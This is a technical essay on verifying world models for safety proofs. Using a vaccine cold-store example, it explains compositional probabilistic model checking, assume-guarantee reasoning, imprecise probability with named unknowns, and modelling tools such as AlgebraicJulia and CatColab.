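Separately, Ammann complains that the software around the kernel was designed for humans. In the previous section's example of two edits that were safe only separately, Lean would catch the conflict if the project included the 8 °C theorem, because the theorem's proof would fail. However, the error message would point to a step in the proof instead of the violated constraint. Ammann also wants many AI agents to work in parallel without rechecking everything after each change. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) addresses part of the problem for hybrid systems by treating model changes as refinements that need proofs. Faster checking and better merging would require substantial engineering, but they don't by themselves require a new modelling language.

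### Whether the model is true

Critics of formal verification argue that the hard part is getting the rules and measurements that a proof would need. They say that biology, chemistry and much of physics have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure a real system's starting state accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification as part of a portfolio, but that many papers about it substantially over-claim.

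This objection applies equally to Lean, KeYmaera X and ARIA's planned language. If someone leaves the store's door open, the proof about 1.5-hour cuts no longer describes the store, whichever of the three was used. A better language is therefore a weak reason to expect better guarantees about a system whose physics is poorly understood.

The language can still affect how easily people find mistakes. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to audit. Explicit parts make that audit easier. The coefficient 0.1 in the store's equation is the wall's conductance, 10, divided by the heat capacity of the contents, 100. An engineer can check each number against a measurement or a data sheet, and can see which one to change if a new wall has a conductance of 15. But a list of parts doesn't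 reveal a part that everyone forgot, such as the door.

Measurements during operation can reveal such an omission. Ammann wants monitors that compare observations with the model, and KeYmaera X's developers already have a method, ModelPlex, for deriving them from verified models. In the model, a store at or above 5 °C warms by at most 2 degrees per hour when the outside air is at 25 °C. If the thermometer shows it warming by 4 degrees per hour under those conditions, something is missing from the model, and the proof no longer shows that the vaccines are safe. The monitor can warn the manager, but whether the warning comes in time depends on how fast the store is warming and what the manager can do about it.

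A proof about the model also doesn't guarantee that the software is safe. Müller (2019) notes that models for verification use real numbers and leave some of the controller's choices open, while the final program uses floating-point numbers and has to settle on one choice. Someone has to prove that translating the model into the program preserves safety, whichever language the model is written in.

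## Does building a model from parts make it cheaper to verify?

Supporters of compositional modelling argue that checking a model's parts one at a time should take less work because each part is smaller than the whole. The objection is that the parts affect each other, so checking their connections may offset the work saved. In the KeYmaera X comparisons, splitting the model sped up the train-control proof but slowed down the cruise-control proof.

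### Why the parts alone aren't enough

Suppose a model records the temperature of a vaccine refrigerator in tenths of a degree from −5 to 25 °C, which gives 301 values, and its thermostat as on or off. The refrigerator then has 602 states. Any state of one refrigerator can occur with any state of another, so two have 602² = 362,404 joint states and three have about 218 million. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for standard probabilistic model checking at about 100 million states, so a model of three refrigerators is already too large to fit in memory.

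Describing the stores as separate components makes the file shorter but leaves the number of joint states unchanged. A tool that joins the components first still has to handle all 218 million states.

Listing the states that each component can reach isn't enough to verify the whole system. For example, suppose two compressors share a generator that can power only one of them at a time. Each compressor can be on or off. If they switch freely, the pair can reach all four combinations, including the overload in which both are on. If each waits for the other to stop before it starts, the pair can reach only the other three. Each compressor's list of states is the same in both designs, so the lists can't show which design is safe.

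Joining components can also make a failure impossible. In the database protocol that Dardik and Kang use as an example, each database is working, prepared, committed or aborted. Two databases have 16 joint states, and without the manager they can reach all of them, including the two in which one has committed and the other has aborted. The manager can reach 9 states by itself, which makes 144 combinations, but the full protocol reaches only 24, none of which has one database committed and the other aborted. An engineer who checks the databases alone will find a failure that can't happen in the full protocol, and needs an assumption about the manager to rule it out.

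### A case where exit probabilities are enough

Suppose a batch of vaccine goes through two stages. In stage A, a van takes the batch from the depot to a clinic. The batch arrives in good condition with probability 0.9 and otherwise spoils. In stage B, the clinic uses the batch with probability 0.7, returns it to the depot with probability 0.2 and lets it spoil with probability 0.1.

```
            0.9            0.7
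depot ──► A ─────► B ─────────► used
          ▲        │
          └─ 0.2 ──┘
```

Let x be the chance that a batch at the start of A is eventually used, and y the chance for a batch at the start of B. Then

x = 0.9y

y = 0.7 + 0.2x.

Substituting gives x = 0.63 + 0.18x, so x = 0.63/0.82 ≈ 0.77. The series 0.63 + 0.18 × 0.63 + 0.18² × 0.63 + ⋯, which has one term for each possible number of returns, gives the same answer.

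Each stage might have a million internal states, covering traffic, weather and the temperature of the van. Once a tool has computed the exit probabilities, the engineer can answer this question without those details. If a better van raises 0.9 to 0.95, the engineer analyses A again, reuses the numbers for B and gets 0.665/0.81 ≈ 0.82.

This works because the clinic treats every batch that arrives in good condition the same way. If a batch's remaining shelf life affects what happens next, B needs a separate entrance for each possible shelf life. With 100 possible shelf lives, the description of A must include 100 exit probabilities for each of A's entrances. A component with such a wide interface may be hardly simpler to describe from the outside than from the inside.

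*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) turned the calculation into a general method. Its components are Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which a policy chooses an action in each state and the next state is then random. Wires lead from the exits of one component to the entrances of another. Only one wire is active at a time, as in tape diagrams, because the process is always in one place. If a component involves no choice of action, its meaning is a matrix that gives the probability of leaving by each exit after arriving at each entrance. Connecting two components in sequence multiplies their matrices, and a loop adds a term for each possible number of rounds, as in the sum above.

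Some quantities need more information than the question itself suggests. Suppose a successful trip takes 3 hours and successful use at the clinic takes another 2. Ignoring returns, the average time spent on successful batches, counting failures as zero, is 0.63 × 5 = 3.15 hours. The corresponding averages for the stages are 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, but these two numbers alone don't determine 3.15. The correct rule also uses the probabilities:

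0.9 × 1.4 + 2.7 × 0.7 = 3.15.

Watanabe and colleagues therefore attach both a probability and an expected reward to every route through a component. They describe the general design problem as finding the least information that must be added to the answer to make it compositional, since anything further means more computation when combining components.

### Components with choices

A policy that is best in one setting can be a poor choice in another. Suppose a dispatcher chooses between two policies for a component with two exits. The first policy reaches the exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and the second with 0.6 and 0.2. If the chance of success from the exits is 0.8 and 0.3, the policies have overall success chances of

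0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54,

so the second is better. If the chances beyond the exits are 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the policies achieve 0.53 and 0.26, and the first is better. Someone who analyses the component before knowing what it will connect to has to keep both.

A policy with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 can be discarded because the first policy is better at both exits. The remaining trade-offs form the Pareto curve, where no policy can do better at one exit without doing worse at another. Watanabe and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Junges and Spaan avoided these trade-offs by making an assumption that in practice limits each component to one exit.

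The 2023 method instead analyses every memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state) and discards the results that are worse in every respect. This takes a lot of computation, since two options in each of 100 states already give 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ policies. In *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) approximate the curve from both sides. They assign a value to each exit and use a standard algorithm to find the best policy for those values, which gives one achievable trade-off and a bound that no policy can exceed. They repeat this with other values until the gap is small, then replace the component with a miniature MDP that has one action for each trade-off found.

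The later method by Watanabe and colleagues works backwards from the goal, so it computes only the trade-offs needed for the rest of the model. It can also reuse earlier results, which they call Pareto caching. Suppose the best possible result is 0.54 when a component's exits are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the same component appears again with exits worth 0.75 and 0.3. The second policy now achieves 0.51, and no policy can exceed 0.54 because neither exit has become more valuable. If a gap of 0.03 is acceptable, the method doesn't need to analyse the component again.

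Small errors can still become large ones in a loop. In one example, a component sends the process back to the start with probability 0.99, and its chance of reaching the goal in each round is between 0.001 and 0.009. Dividing by 1 − 0.99 turns that 0.008 uncertainty into an overall chance between 0.1 and 0.9. But when two components connect in one direction only, the combined error is at most the second component's error plus the first component's error multiplied by its number of exits, apart from errors in combining the curves.

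### What the experiments found

Watanabe and colleagues tested their 2023 program, a Python prototype called CompMDP, on three families of models: patrols through the rooms, floors and buildings of a neighbourhood, a wholesale business, and batches of network packets. For the 2024 papers they used rounds of a dice game, and chains and grids of rooms in which each room is a small grid with holes and unreliable movement. The results below compare these methods with established model checkers that build the whole model, PRISM in 2023 and Storm in 2024.

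| Model | Compositional method | States | Time as a whole | Time by components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 batches of packets | CompMDP | 250,000 | 65 s | 1 s |
| Neighbourhood patrol | CompMDP | 100 million | Over 1,200 s | 22 s |
| Chain of 10 large rooms | Pareto curves | 110,000 | 1 s | 22 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | Pareto curves | 21 million | 258 s | 22 s |
| One-way grid of 62,500 large rooms | Pareto curves | 660 million | Out of memory | 141 s |
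| Two-way grid of 40,000 small rooms | Pareto curves | 3.4 million | 145 s | Over 900 s |
| Two-way grid of 40,000 small rooms | Backwards from the goal | 3.4 million | 126 s | 187 s |
| One-way grid of 250,000 small rooms | Backwards from the goal | 21 million | Over 900 s | 100 s |

Most of the savings in the chains come from repetition. The chains contain only a few kinds of room, so the compositional method takes 22 seconds for 10 rooms and also for 4,000. For the short chain, analysing each kind of room takes longer than checking the whole model. CompMDP's results also depend on repetition. When the researchers gave identical components different names, so that twice as many counted as distinct, the time for one patrol model doubled from 21 to 42 seconds.

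Two-way grids are hard because each room can have four exits, and the process can return to a room it has already left. Watanabe and colleagues report that components with more than three exits are difficult for the Pareto method. Working backwards from the goal solved the two-way grids that had timed out, but checking each grid as a whole was still faster.

Splitting a model as finely as possible is often a mistake. CompMDP timed out on the packet models when it split them into single states. It got the one-second result by keeping each batch of 100 packets whole and composing only the batches. Watanabe and colleagues recommend starting by composing about half of the layers, since the best level isn't known beforehand.

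Caching also takes time. On one looped chain, Pareto caching took 47 seconds, 26 of them spent reading the cache, while a version that reused only exact matches took 13. Each of the two most successful variants of the backwards method solves some problems in under ten seconds that the other can't finish in 15 minutes, so a user would have to know which to run, or run both. Watanabe and colleagues prove that any answer the method returns is within the requested error, but they can't guarantee that it will finish.

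These benchmarks favour composition because the researchers built them as string diagrams. Finding a good decomposition of an existing model is still an open problem. The comparisons also depend on the set-up. Checking a chain of 100 large rooms as a whole took 10 seconds in the first 2024 paper, but a chain with the same number of states timed out in the second. The evidence for very large savings on repetitive models is strong, but the exact ratios may not carry over to other models or tools.

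The earlier methods for string diagrams of MDPs dealt only with rewards and with reaching a goal once. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) covers goals that a system must reach again and again with probability 1, such as a store returning to 5 °C after every power cut.

### Components that run at the same time

The rooms and delivery stages follow one another, so joining them adds their state counts. A chain of 2,000 rooms with 10,000 states each has 20 million states. Three vaccine stores run at the same time, so their state counts multiply. Watanabe and colleagues say their approach seems better suited to sequential tasks than to parallel systems, for which they expect exit probabilities to be far from enough. In 2024 they still described the parallel case as a challenge for future work. Most of a physical world model is parallel, since the weather,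 the grid and the stores all change at once.

For parallel components, the main approach is to check each one under an assumption about the others, as with contracts. Suppose two stores with 602 states each take turns using the generator. To prove that they never overload it, a tool can replace the second store with a two-state summary of whether that store is using the generator. Checking the first store with this summary involves at most 1,204 states, and so does checking that the second store fits the summary, while checking both stores together could involve 362,404.

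Checking the parts separately takes less work only if a small summary can be found. If the first store's safety depended on the exact temperature of the second, the summary might need all 602 states, and verification would then take no less work. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, hoped to use this kind of reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstract modules. According to the thesis *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, the difficulty of writing assumptions by hand also limited how much researchers could evaluate the method.

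Programs that learn assumptions made a broader test possible. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes a framework that uses the learning algorithm L*. L* queries a model checker about whether particular sequences of events should be allowed, then proposes an assumption. The model checker tests the assumption, and L* uses any counterexample to improve it.

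In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), the journal version of their study, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke used automatically generated assumptions to test whether this kind of decomposition helps. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system in two, using the verification tools FLAVERS and LTSA. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. The divided check could handle a larger system than the ordinary one in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. They called the result discouraging, although preliminary.

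This result is more damaging to the case for composition because Cobleigh and colleagues tried every two-way division and still found few improvements. An engineer normally has to pick one division without knowing how the others would perform, and a system of ten parts has 511 of them.

However, dividing a system in two has limited benefit. Dividing six vaccine stores into two groups of three leaves 218 million states in each group, before any assumption is added. The contract for stores with shared walls let an engineer check each store separately, assuming only that its neighbours stay at or below 8 °C. Ten such stores need ten small checks, or one if the stores are identical. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt automatic two-way division, but it doesn't test proofs in which someone who understands the system supplies a simple assumption for every part.

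### Later work on finding assumptions

Since the size of an assumption determines much of the computation verification requires, later researchers looked for other ways to construct assumptions. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou start with a simplified version of a component and add detail only when a check fails. The L* methods produce deterministic automata, in which each event leads to a single next state. Bobaru and colleagues drop that restriction, which can make an assumption much smaller.

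For probabilistic systems, Komuravelli and colleagues note that earlier learning methods might never finish. Their own method can guarantee an answer, but the learning problem becomes undecidable if the learner must always propose an assumption with as few states as possible. A user may therefore have to choose between a method that is sure to finish and one that keeps the assumption small. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) continues this research for components whose probabilities are unknown parameters.

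Dardik and Kang's results are more encouraging, partly because they compare composition with searching for a single invariant for the whole protocol. Their proofs cover any number of databases, so a tool can't list all the states and has to search for an inductive invariant instead. An invariant for one component is easier to find because only that component's own steps have to preserve it. Their two case studies provide evidence that searching by component can be more efficient, but one needed human help, and two cases are too few to show how often the advantage occurs.

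### An experiment for realistic world models

Composition is most likely to reduce the work of verification when a model contains many copies of a few components, each component has few inputs and outputs, and a simple assumption about its neighbours is enough to prove it safe. A chain of identical delivery stages meets the first two conditions, and a row of well-insulated stores can meet all three. A hospital where every department affects every other through staff, infections and electricity may meet none. The number of connections isn't always a good guide to difficulty, because twenty signals that only need to stay within fixed limits can be easier to handle than one temperature whose exact value matters at every moment.

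None of these experiments used the kind of world model ARIA wants, which combines differential equations, random events and choices without probabilities. A fair test could use a regional vaccine supply chain with dozens of stores, vans and generators. Engineers would divide the model into components before learning which properties had to be proved, so that they couldn't choose a division to suit the proof. Some verification teams would then work by components and others on the whole model, all trying to prove the same properties with the same error limits. The whole-model teams should be free to exploit symmetry and to simplify the model automatically. If composition beats only a tool that lists every state, the benefit may come from recognizing repeated parts, which doesn't require a compositional language.

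The researchers would also need to vary one feature at a time. They could give every store slightly different insulation to remove the repetition, let the stores exchange more values to widen the interfaces, and make the shared walls thinner to strengthen the coupling. If the advantage disappeared as soon as the stores differed, reuse would explain most of it. The effort counted for each proof should include failed attempts and the hours people spend finding assumptions, since a check that runs in ten seconds could take an expert a week to prepare.

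Finally, the teams should replace one store's cooling unit and repeat the verification. If the store still meets its contract with the new unit, the compositional proof needs one new check, while the other teams may have to start again. The string-diagram experiments timed only the first verification. If engineers change a model every week, composition could be worth the extra work even if the first proof is no faster.

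## Can one language express both chance and ignorance?

A safety model of the vaccine store must represent both chance and ignorance. Assuming that a good and a poor grid are equally likely gives a breach chance of 0.118 per power cut, which understates the danger if the grid is poor. Dropping the probabilities and allowing cuts of any length makes it impossible to prove the store safe, because a long enough cut always causes a breach. With the credal sets that ARIA suggests, the model can keep the known odds, leave the grid's quality unspecified and give a range of 0.039 to 0.197 for the breach chance per cut.

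*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the difference between chance and ignorance with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either other colour. No single distribution justifies this preference, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3.

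### Sets of distributions

A distribution over red, green and blue is a triple of probabilities that sum to 1. These triples form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of one colour. To represent ignorance, a modeller uses a set of triples instead of a single triple. The set is convex if, whenever it contains p and q, it also contains every mixture rp + (1 − r)q with r between 0 and 1. For Ellsberg's urn, the set is the line segment from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to (1/3, 0, 2/3).

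An event then has a lowest and a highest probability. Both are 1/3 for red, while green ranges from 0 to 2/3. The probability of an event changes linearly along any segment in the set, so its extremes occur at corners. A program can therefore store only the corners.

Convexity also ensures that the way steps are grouped doesn't change the result. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) point out in *noDice* that if we combine unknown choices and probabilities naively, running one step and then a block of the next two can give a different result from running the first two as a block and then the last step. Both *noDice* and *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) use convex sets.

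### Two programs that should differ

Another problem concerns the order of independent steps. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) isolates this problem in a language with "if", named intermediate results and two commands. The command "bernoulli" tosses a fair coin, and "knight", named after the economist Frank Knight, draws "true" or "false" from an urn with an unknown mixture. Each urn allows only one draw, so a program can't estimate the mixture by drawing repeatedly.

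Here are two programs:

```
Program 1                          Program 2

x ← knight                         x ← knight
z ← bernoulli                      y ← knight
if z                               z ← bernoulli
  then (if x then red else green)  if z
  else (if x then red else blue)     then (if x then red else green)
                                     else (if y then red else blue)
```

In Program 1, the result is certainly red if x is true. If x is false, green and blue each have probability ½. The convex set is the segment between (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½), on which green and blue are always equally likely.

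Program 2 has four corners, one for each combination of x and y. The two new ones are (½, ½, 0), where x is false and y is true, and (½, 0, ½), where x is true and y is false. Suppose a bet pays £10 on green and costs £10 on blue. Its expected value is zero in Program 1, but in Program 2 it can be anything from −£5 to £5.

### How reasonable laws make them equal

Liell-Cock and Staton want the language to obey three laws. Commutativity lets two lines swap places if neither uses the other's result. The affine law lets a line be deleted if its result is never used. Hoisting lets a line that begins both branches of an "if" move in front of the "if", provided the test doesn't depend on that line. Under the first two laws, a program means the same as a diagram of its data flow, as in a Markov category.

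The laws turn Program 1 into Program 2:

1. Swap the first two lines, so that the coin toss comes first.
2. Use hoisting in reverse to move "x ← knight" into both branches.
3. Rename x to y in the "else" branch, which is harmless because the name of a local variable has no meaning.
4. Add an unused draw to each branch, so that both now draw x and y.
5. Hoist both draws out in front of the "if".
6. Move the coin toss back to the end.

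After the second step, the program reads:

```
z ← bernoulli
if z
  then (x ← knight; if x then red else green)
  else (x ← knight; if x then red else blue)
```

This text is ambiguous. The two branches may draw from the same urn, as in Program 1, or from different urns, as in Program 2.

The usual convex-set semantics resolves the ambiguity by breaking commutativity. If the unknown draw comes first, the set has the two corners of Program 1. If the coin toss comes first, the semantics computes a set for each branch, one from red to green and one from red to blue, then averages every member of one with every member of the other. The resulting set has the four corners of Program 2, so the first step of the derivation fails. Liell-Cock and Staton note that this apparently contradicts a lemma Bart Jacobs published in 2008.

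A shorter argument explains why no clever choice of sets can avoid the conflict. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between them. Suppose that both operations are symmetric, that choosing between two identical options changes nothing, and that the two kinds of choice can swap places. Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u)

= (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t)

= (t + u) ⊕ (u + t)

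= (t + u) ⊕ (t + u)

= t + u.

Ignorance would be the same as a fair coin. For the store, the unknown grid would again have equal odds, and the range from 0.039 to 0.197 would shrink to the single value 0.118. Earlier semantics avoided this by giving up one or more of the laws. In one, for example, tossing a coin to choose between two identical options is not the same as taking that option without a toss.

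### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton instead make programmers specify which urn they mean. The label a₁ in "knight(a₁)" names an unknown. Two branches that both contain "knight(a₁)" refer to the same unknown, whatever their local variables are called, while "knight(a₂)" refers to a different one. The third step of the derivation can still rename x to y, but not a₁ to a₂, so the two programs remain distinct.

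The meaning of a program is now a table with one distribution for each setting of its named unknowns. Program 1 has one name and two rows:

| Setting | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ false | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Program 2 has two names and four rows. In general, k names give 2ᵏ rows, and the convex set consists of all mixtures of the rows.

The names also block the argument that reduced ignorance to a coin. The second line of that argument swaps t and u in one half of the expression but not in the other. With names, swapping the options means reading "true" as "false" for that unknown, and the swap must apply everywhere the program reads it.

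Each program is labelled with its set of names, called its grade. When a modeller joins two programs in sequence or in parallel, the resulting grade contains the names from both. If both programs use the same name, such as a₁, for unrelated unknowns, the modeller first renames one, since otherwise the joined model would treat them as the same unknown. Renaming never changes the convex set. A Markov category whose morphisms carry such labels is called a graded Markov category. All three laws hold in this one, up to differences in names.

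Two theorems justify the extra notation. The first is that named programs give bounds at least as tight as those from the usual semantics. Joining two named programs and then computing the convex set always gives a set contained in the one obtained by first replacing each program with convex sets and then joining those. The usual semantics can give looser bounds because it allows the unknown to be resolved differently for each intermediate result.

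The second theorem shows that the names carry no surplus information. Declaring any more programs equal would break the laws of composition or equate programs with different convex sets. The proof places a program inside a larger one that tosses a coin. On heads it runs the original program, and on tails it reports how the unknowns were set. The larger program's convex set has one corner for each setting, and that corner determines the original program's distribution for that setting. Programs with different tables therefore produce larger programs with different convex sets.

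### Two stores on unknown grids

Suppose two stores each have one power cut, with a mean length of half an hour on a good grid and one hour on a poor one. Nobody gives odds for the two. Once the means are fixed, the cuts are independent. A hospital wants to know the chance that the first store breaches its limit and the second does not, since the second could then take over the vaccines. There are four cases:

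| Mean at first store | Mean at second store | Chance that only the first breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.039 × 0.961 ≈ 0.037 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.197 × 0.803 ≈ 0.158 |
| 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 0.039 × 0.803 ≈ 0.031 |
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.197 × 0.961 ≈ 0.189 |

If the stores share a grid, they share one named unknown, so only the cases with equal means can occur and the chance lies between 0.037 and 0.158. If each store has its own grid, there are two named unknowns, so all four cases are possible and the chance lies between 0.031 and 0.189. In either setup, any mixture of the possible cases gives a chance within the range.

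Both models give the same range for the chance that both stores breach, 0.0015 to 0.039, because the extremes occur when both means are short or both are long, cases that both models allow. An engineer who asked only about this chance could therefore use the wrong names without noticing.

With separate grids, the usual convex-set semantics gives a looser answer to some questions. Take the chance that exactly one store breaches. With two names it is at most 0.316, when both means are one hour. Without names, the second store's mean may depend on what happened at the first. It can be short after a breach and long otherwise, which raises the maximum to

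0.197 × 0.961 + 0.803 × 0.197 ≈ 0.347.

This would be absurd for the quality of an existing grid, but right for an attacker who watches the first store before deciding what to do to the second. Liell-Cock and Staton acknowledge that their laws may matter less in other uses of unknown choice, such as program refinement. Their language can still describe the attacker by giving the second store one name to use after a breach and another to use otherwise. This requires more names, and each additional name doubles the number of rows.

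### Diagrams with a third kind of wire

Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, draw the names. Besides its input and output wires, a box may have grading wires that enter from below, one for each unknown. With k for "knight" and b for the box that turns grid quality into a breach or no breach, the two models are:

```
one unknown, copied to both       a separate unknown for each

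      ┌── b ── A                  k ── b ── A
k ────●                           │
│     └── b ── B                  a₁
a₁                                k ── b ── B
                                  │
                                  a₂
```

The copy symbol is on the output wire. Grading wires cannot be copied, because that would force two unknowns to be equal and so could shrink the convex set. Changes of grade may only reorder the names or add unused ones.

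Sarkis and Zanasi found a complete set of laws for a version in which all values are true or false. They started from the complete laws for probabilistic circuits without conditioning, then added the box k and a single equation, under which drawing from an urn and discarding the result is the same as not drawing. Completeness follows from a general theorem on combining laws for the ordinary wires with laws for the grading wires. Two diagrams are equal in this system when their tables match row by row. Sarkis and Zanasi also show how to add a conditioning gate.

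They used the same method to derive the laws for Gaussian noise in a new way. In this derivation, the grading wires carry noise instead of ignorance, so the result covers continuous values but doesn't combine them with unknown choices.

### A working prototype

In 2024 Liell-Cock and Staton left open how to calculate answers in a language that expresses both chance and ignorance. Their 2026 paper presents IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. A program's type includes the names of its unknowns, and the compiler reports an error if someone joins two programs that use the same name. A "tag" command adds a prefix to every name in a component, so a modeller can use the component twice with separate unknowns.

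IMP translates a program into a binary decision diagram, a compact flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Each coin toss becomes a question with fixed probabilities, and each unknown becomes one whose probabilities are left open. Liell-Cock and Staton stress that existing methods for probabilistic programs work unchanged up to this point. The exact method then evaluates the diagram once for every setting of the unknowns. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. After four evaluations, the method finds that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

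With 30 unknowns, the exact method would need about a billion evaluations, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. IMP therefore offers two shortcuts. One searches for the extremes by following gradients, but it may stop at a value that isn't the true extreme. In tests on a version of Ellsberg's urn with more colours, it stayed accurate up to nine colours. The other computes with intervals in a single pass. Its bounds always contain the true range but are often too wide, because it doesn't use the fact that the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to 1. For the two stores on a shared grid, its rules would give 0 to 0.195 instead of 0.037 to 0.158. The interval method is still the better shortcut for a safety proof, because a gradient search can miss the worst case.

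IMP also supports conditioning. It updates each setting of the unknowns separately and discards a setting only if the evidence is impossible there. If the stores share a grid and the first has just breached, the chance of a breach at the second still ranges from 0.039 to 0.197, as before. A breach makes a poor grid more likely, but the range doesn't change because the manager has given no odds on the grid's condition that could be updated.

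Even a rough opinion changes this. If the manager puts the probability of a poor grid between 0.25 and 0.75, the chance of a breach at the second store starts between 0.078 and 0.157. After a breach at the first store, it rises to between 0.138 and 0.187. A modelling language that includes ignorance therefore also needs to express partial ignorance, for example with IMP's command for a coin whose bias lies in a given interval.

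### Time and continuous state

All these results concern finite sets of values and programs without loops. Loops are a problem even when the set of values is finite. If the grid may change every day, a one-year model needs 365 names, and a model that runs until the first breach needs a number of names that isn't fixed in advance. The convex sets can then have infinitely many corners, which the 2024 theory doesn't cover. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that quasi-Borel spaces might help with functions as values, and their 2026 paper still lists continuous distributions as a future challenge.

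Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, comes closest to components with states and wirings. He extends Myers's theory of systems to runs that unfold over a sequence or branching graph of time steps. He keeps joint distributions over whole runs because a separate distribution for each step isn't enough. For example, we can't work out the chance that the thermostat switches every time from the chance that it is on at each reading. His machines update deterministically, with an extra input that supplies the uncertainty, and he states that this input can also carry named unknowns.

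To join the runs of two systems, however, Wang has to assume that the systems are independent once their shared interface is fixed. As with stochastic machines, the modeller therefore has to include shared weather explicitly.

*Graded Monad Coalgebras for Continuous-Time Transition Systems* (Di Lavore, Forster and Román, 2026) uses grades differently, to record elapsed time. Its main law is that running a system for s hours and then t hours is the same as running it for s + t hours. One of its examples has two components that break and are repaired at random, like a pair of cooling units. The paper mentions named unknown choices only as related work, so it covers chance and time but not ignorance.

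Infra-Bayesianism, which Dalrymple's early plan called for, uses sets of distributions to study how an agent should learn and act when it prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Its main texts are mathematical essays that Kosoy and Appel published online from 2020 onwards. Liell-Cock and Staton cite the essays but don't build on them, so infra-Bayesianism remains a separate theory rather than a ready-made semantics for joining components.

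One language can express both chance and ignorance for finite programs without loops. The laws are consistent, the true-or-false version has complete diagram laws, and a prototype calculates the ranges. The vaccine store needs more than this, because its outside temperature is an unknown curve. Suppose the mean cut is one hour and the air stays between 25 and 35 °C. Warmer air can only heat the store faster, so the chance of a breach ranges from 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197 at a constant 25 °C to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 at a constant 35 °C.

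That shortcut fails when a thermostat reacts to the temperature, since a warm hour may switch the cooling on earlier and leave the store colder when the power fails. A general result would have to let a name stand for a whole curve, keep the three laws when outputs feed back into inputs, and guarantee that the bounds computed from the components contain every breach probability the joined system can have. It would also need a way to compute those bounds without checking each of the infinitely many curves.

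## Who uses these languages, and for what?

Category theorists say their languages will help scientists and engineers build models faster, combine them more easily and make fewer mistakes. Software for testing this claim now exists, and people have applied it to epidemics, defence planning and medicine supply chains. Most accounts of these projects come from the developers, who describe what they built but seldom compare it with ordinary tools.

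### AlgebraicJulia

AlgebraicJulia is a family of packages for the programming language Julia. Its core package, Catlab, handles the diagrams and the rules for joining them, and other packages build on it for particular kinds of model. The project is still active. Patterson, Lynch and colleagues released version 0.17.5 of Catlab in March 2026 (*AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl*). Contributors include people at Topos Institute, the University of Florida and the University of Saskatchewan, who also did much of the applied work.

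The epidemic packages can glue Petri nets or stock-flow diagrams together at shared populations. They can also stratify a model, which means splitting its populations into groups. To separate young people from old in a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, an epidemiologist writes a second, small model of the age groups and labels the parts of both models by type, such as infection, recovery or ageing. The software then makes one part for every pair of parts, one from each model, that have the same label. This construction is called a pullback. The resulting model has six populations, two recovery transitions, three ageing transitions (one for each disease state) and four infection transitions, because people of either age can infect people of either age. With ten age groups there would be 100 infection transitions, and someone writing them by hand could easily leave one out.

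Decapodes, the package for physics, solves partial differential equations, which Modelica cannot express directly. It uses the discrete exterior calculus, in which some quantities belong to the points of a mesh and others to its edges. For heat, temperatures belong to points and temperature differences to edges. If three neighbouring points in a row are at 5, 6 and 9 °C, the differences are 1 and 3, so the middle point gains heat in proportion to 3 − 1 = 2. Equations for fluids use the same few operations, so a modeller can build models of different kinds of physics from shared pieces.

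### CatColab, release by release

AlgebraicJulia requires its users to program, while Topos's newer software, CatColab, runs in a web browser. Patterson (2024) wrote on a category theorists' forum that CatColab's aim is to make such modelling accessible to people with no training in mathematics.

A CatColab user first chooses a logic, such as Petri nets or database schemas, each defined by a double theory. The user then builds a model in that logic and runs analyses on it. The developers' announcements, from Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), give this history:

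| Release | Announced | Main additions | Limits the developers mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hummingbird | October 2024 | First public version | "Pre-alpha" |
| 0.2 Wren | February 2025 | Accounts, sharing, small databases, a link to Decapodes | Still experimental; the link is complicated to set up |
| 0.4 Robin (with 0.3) | January 2026 | Petri nets, joining of models | Joining works only in the simplest logics |
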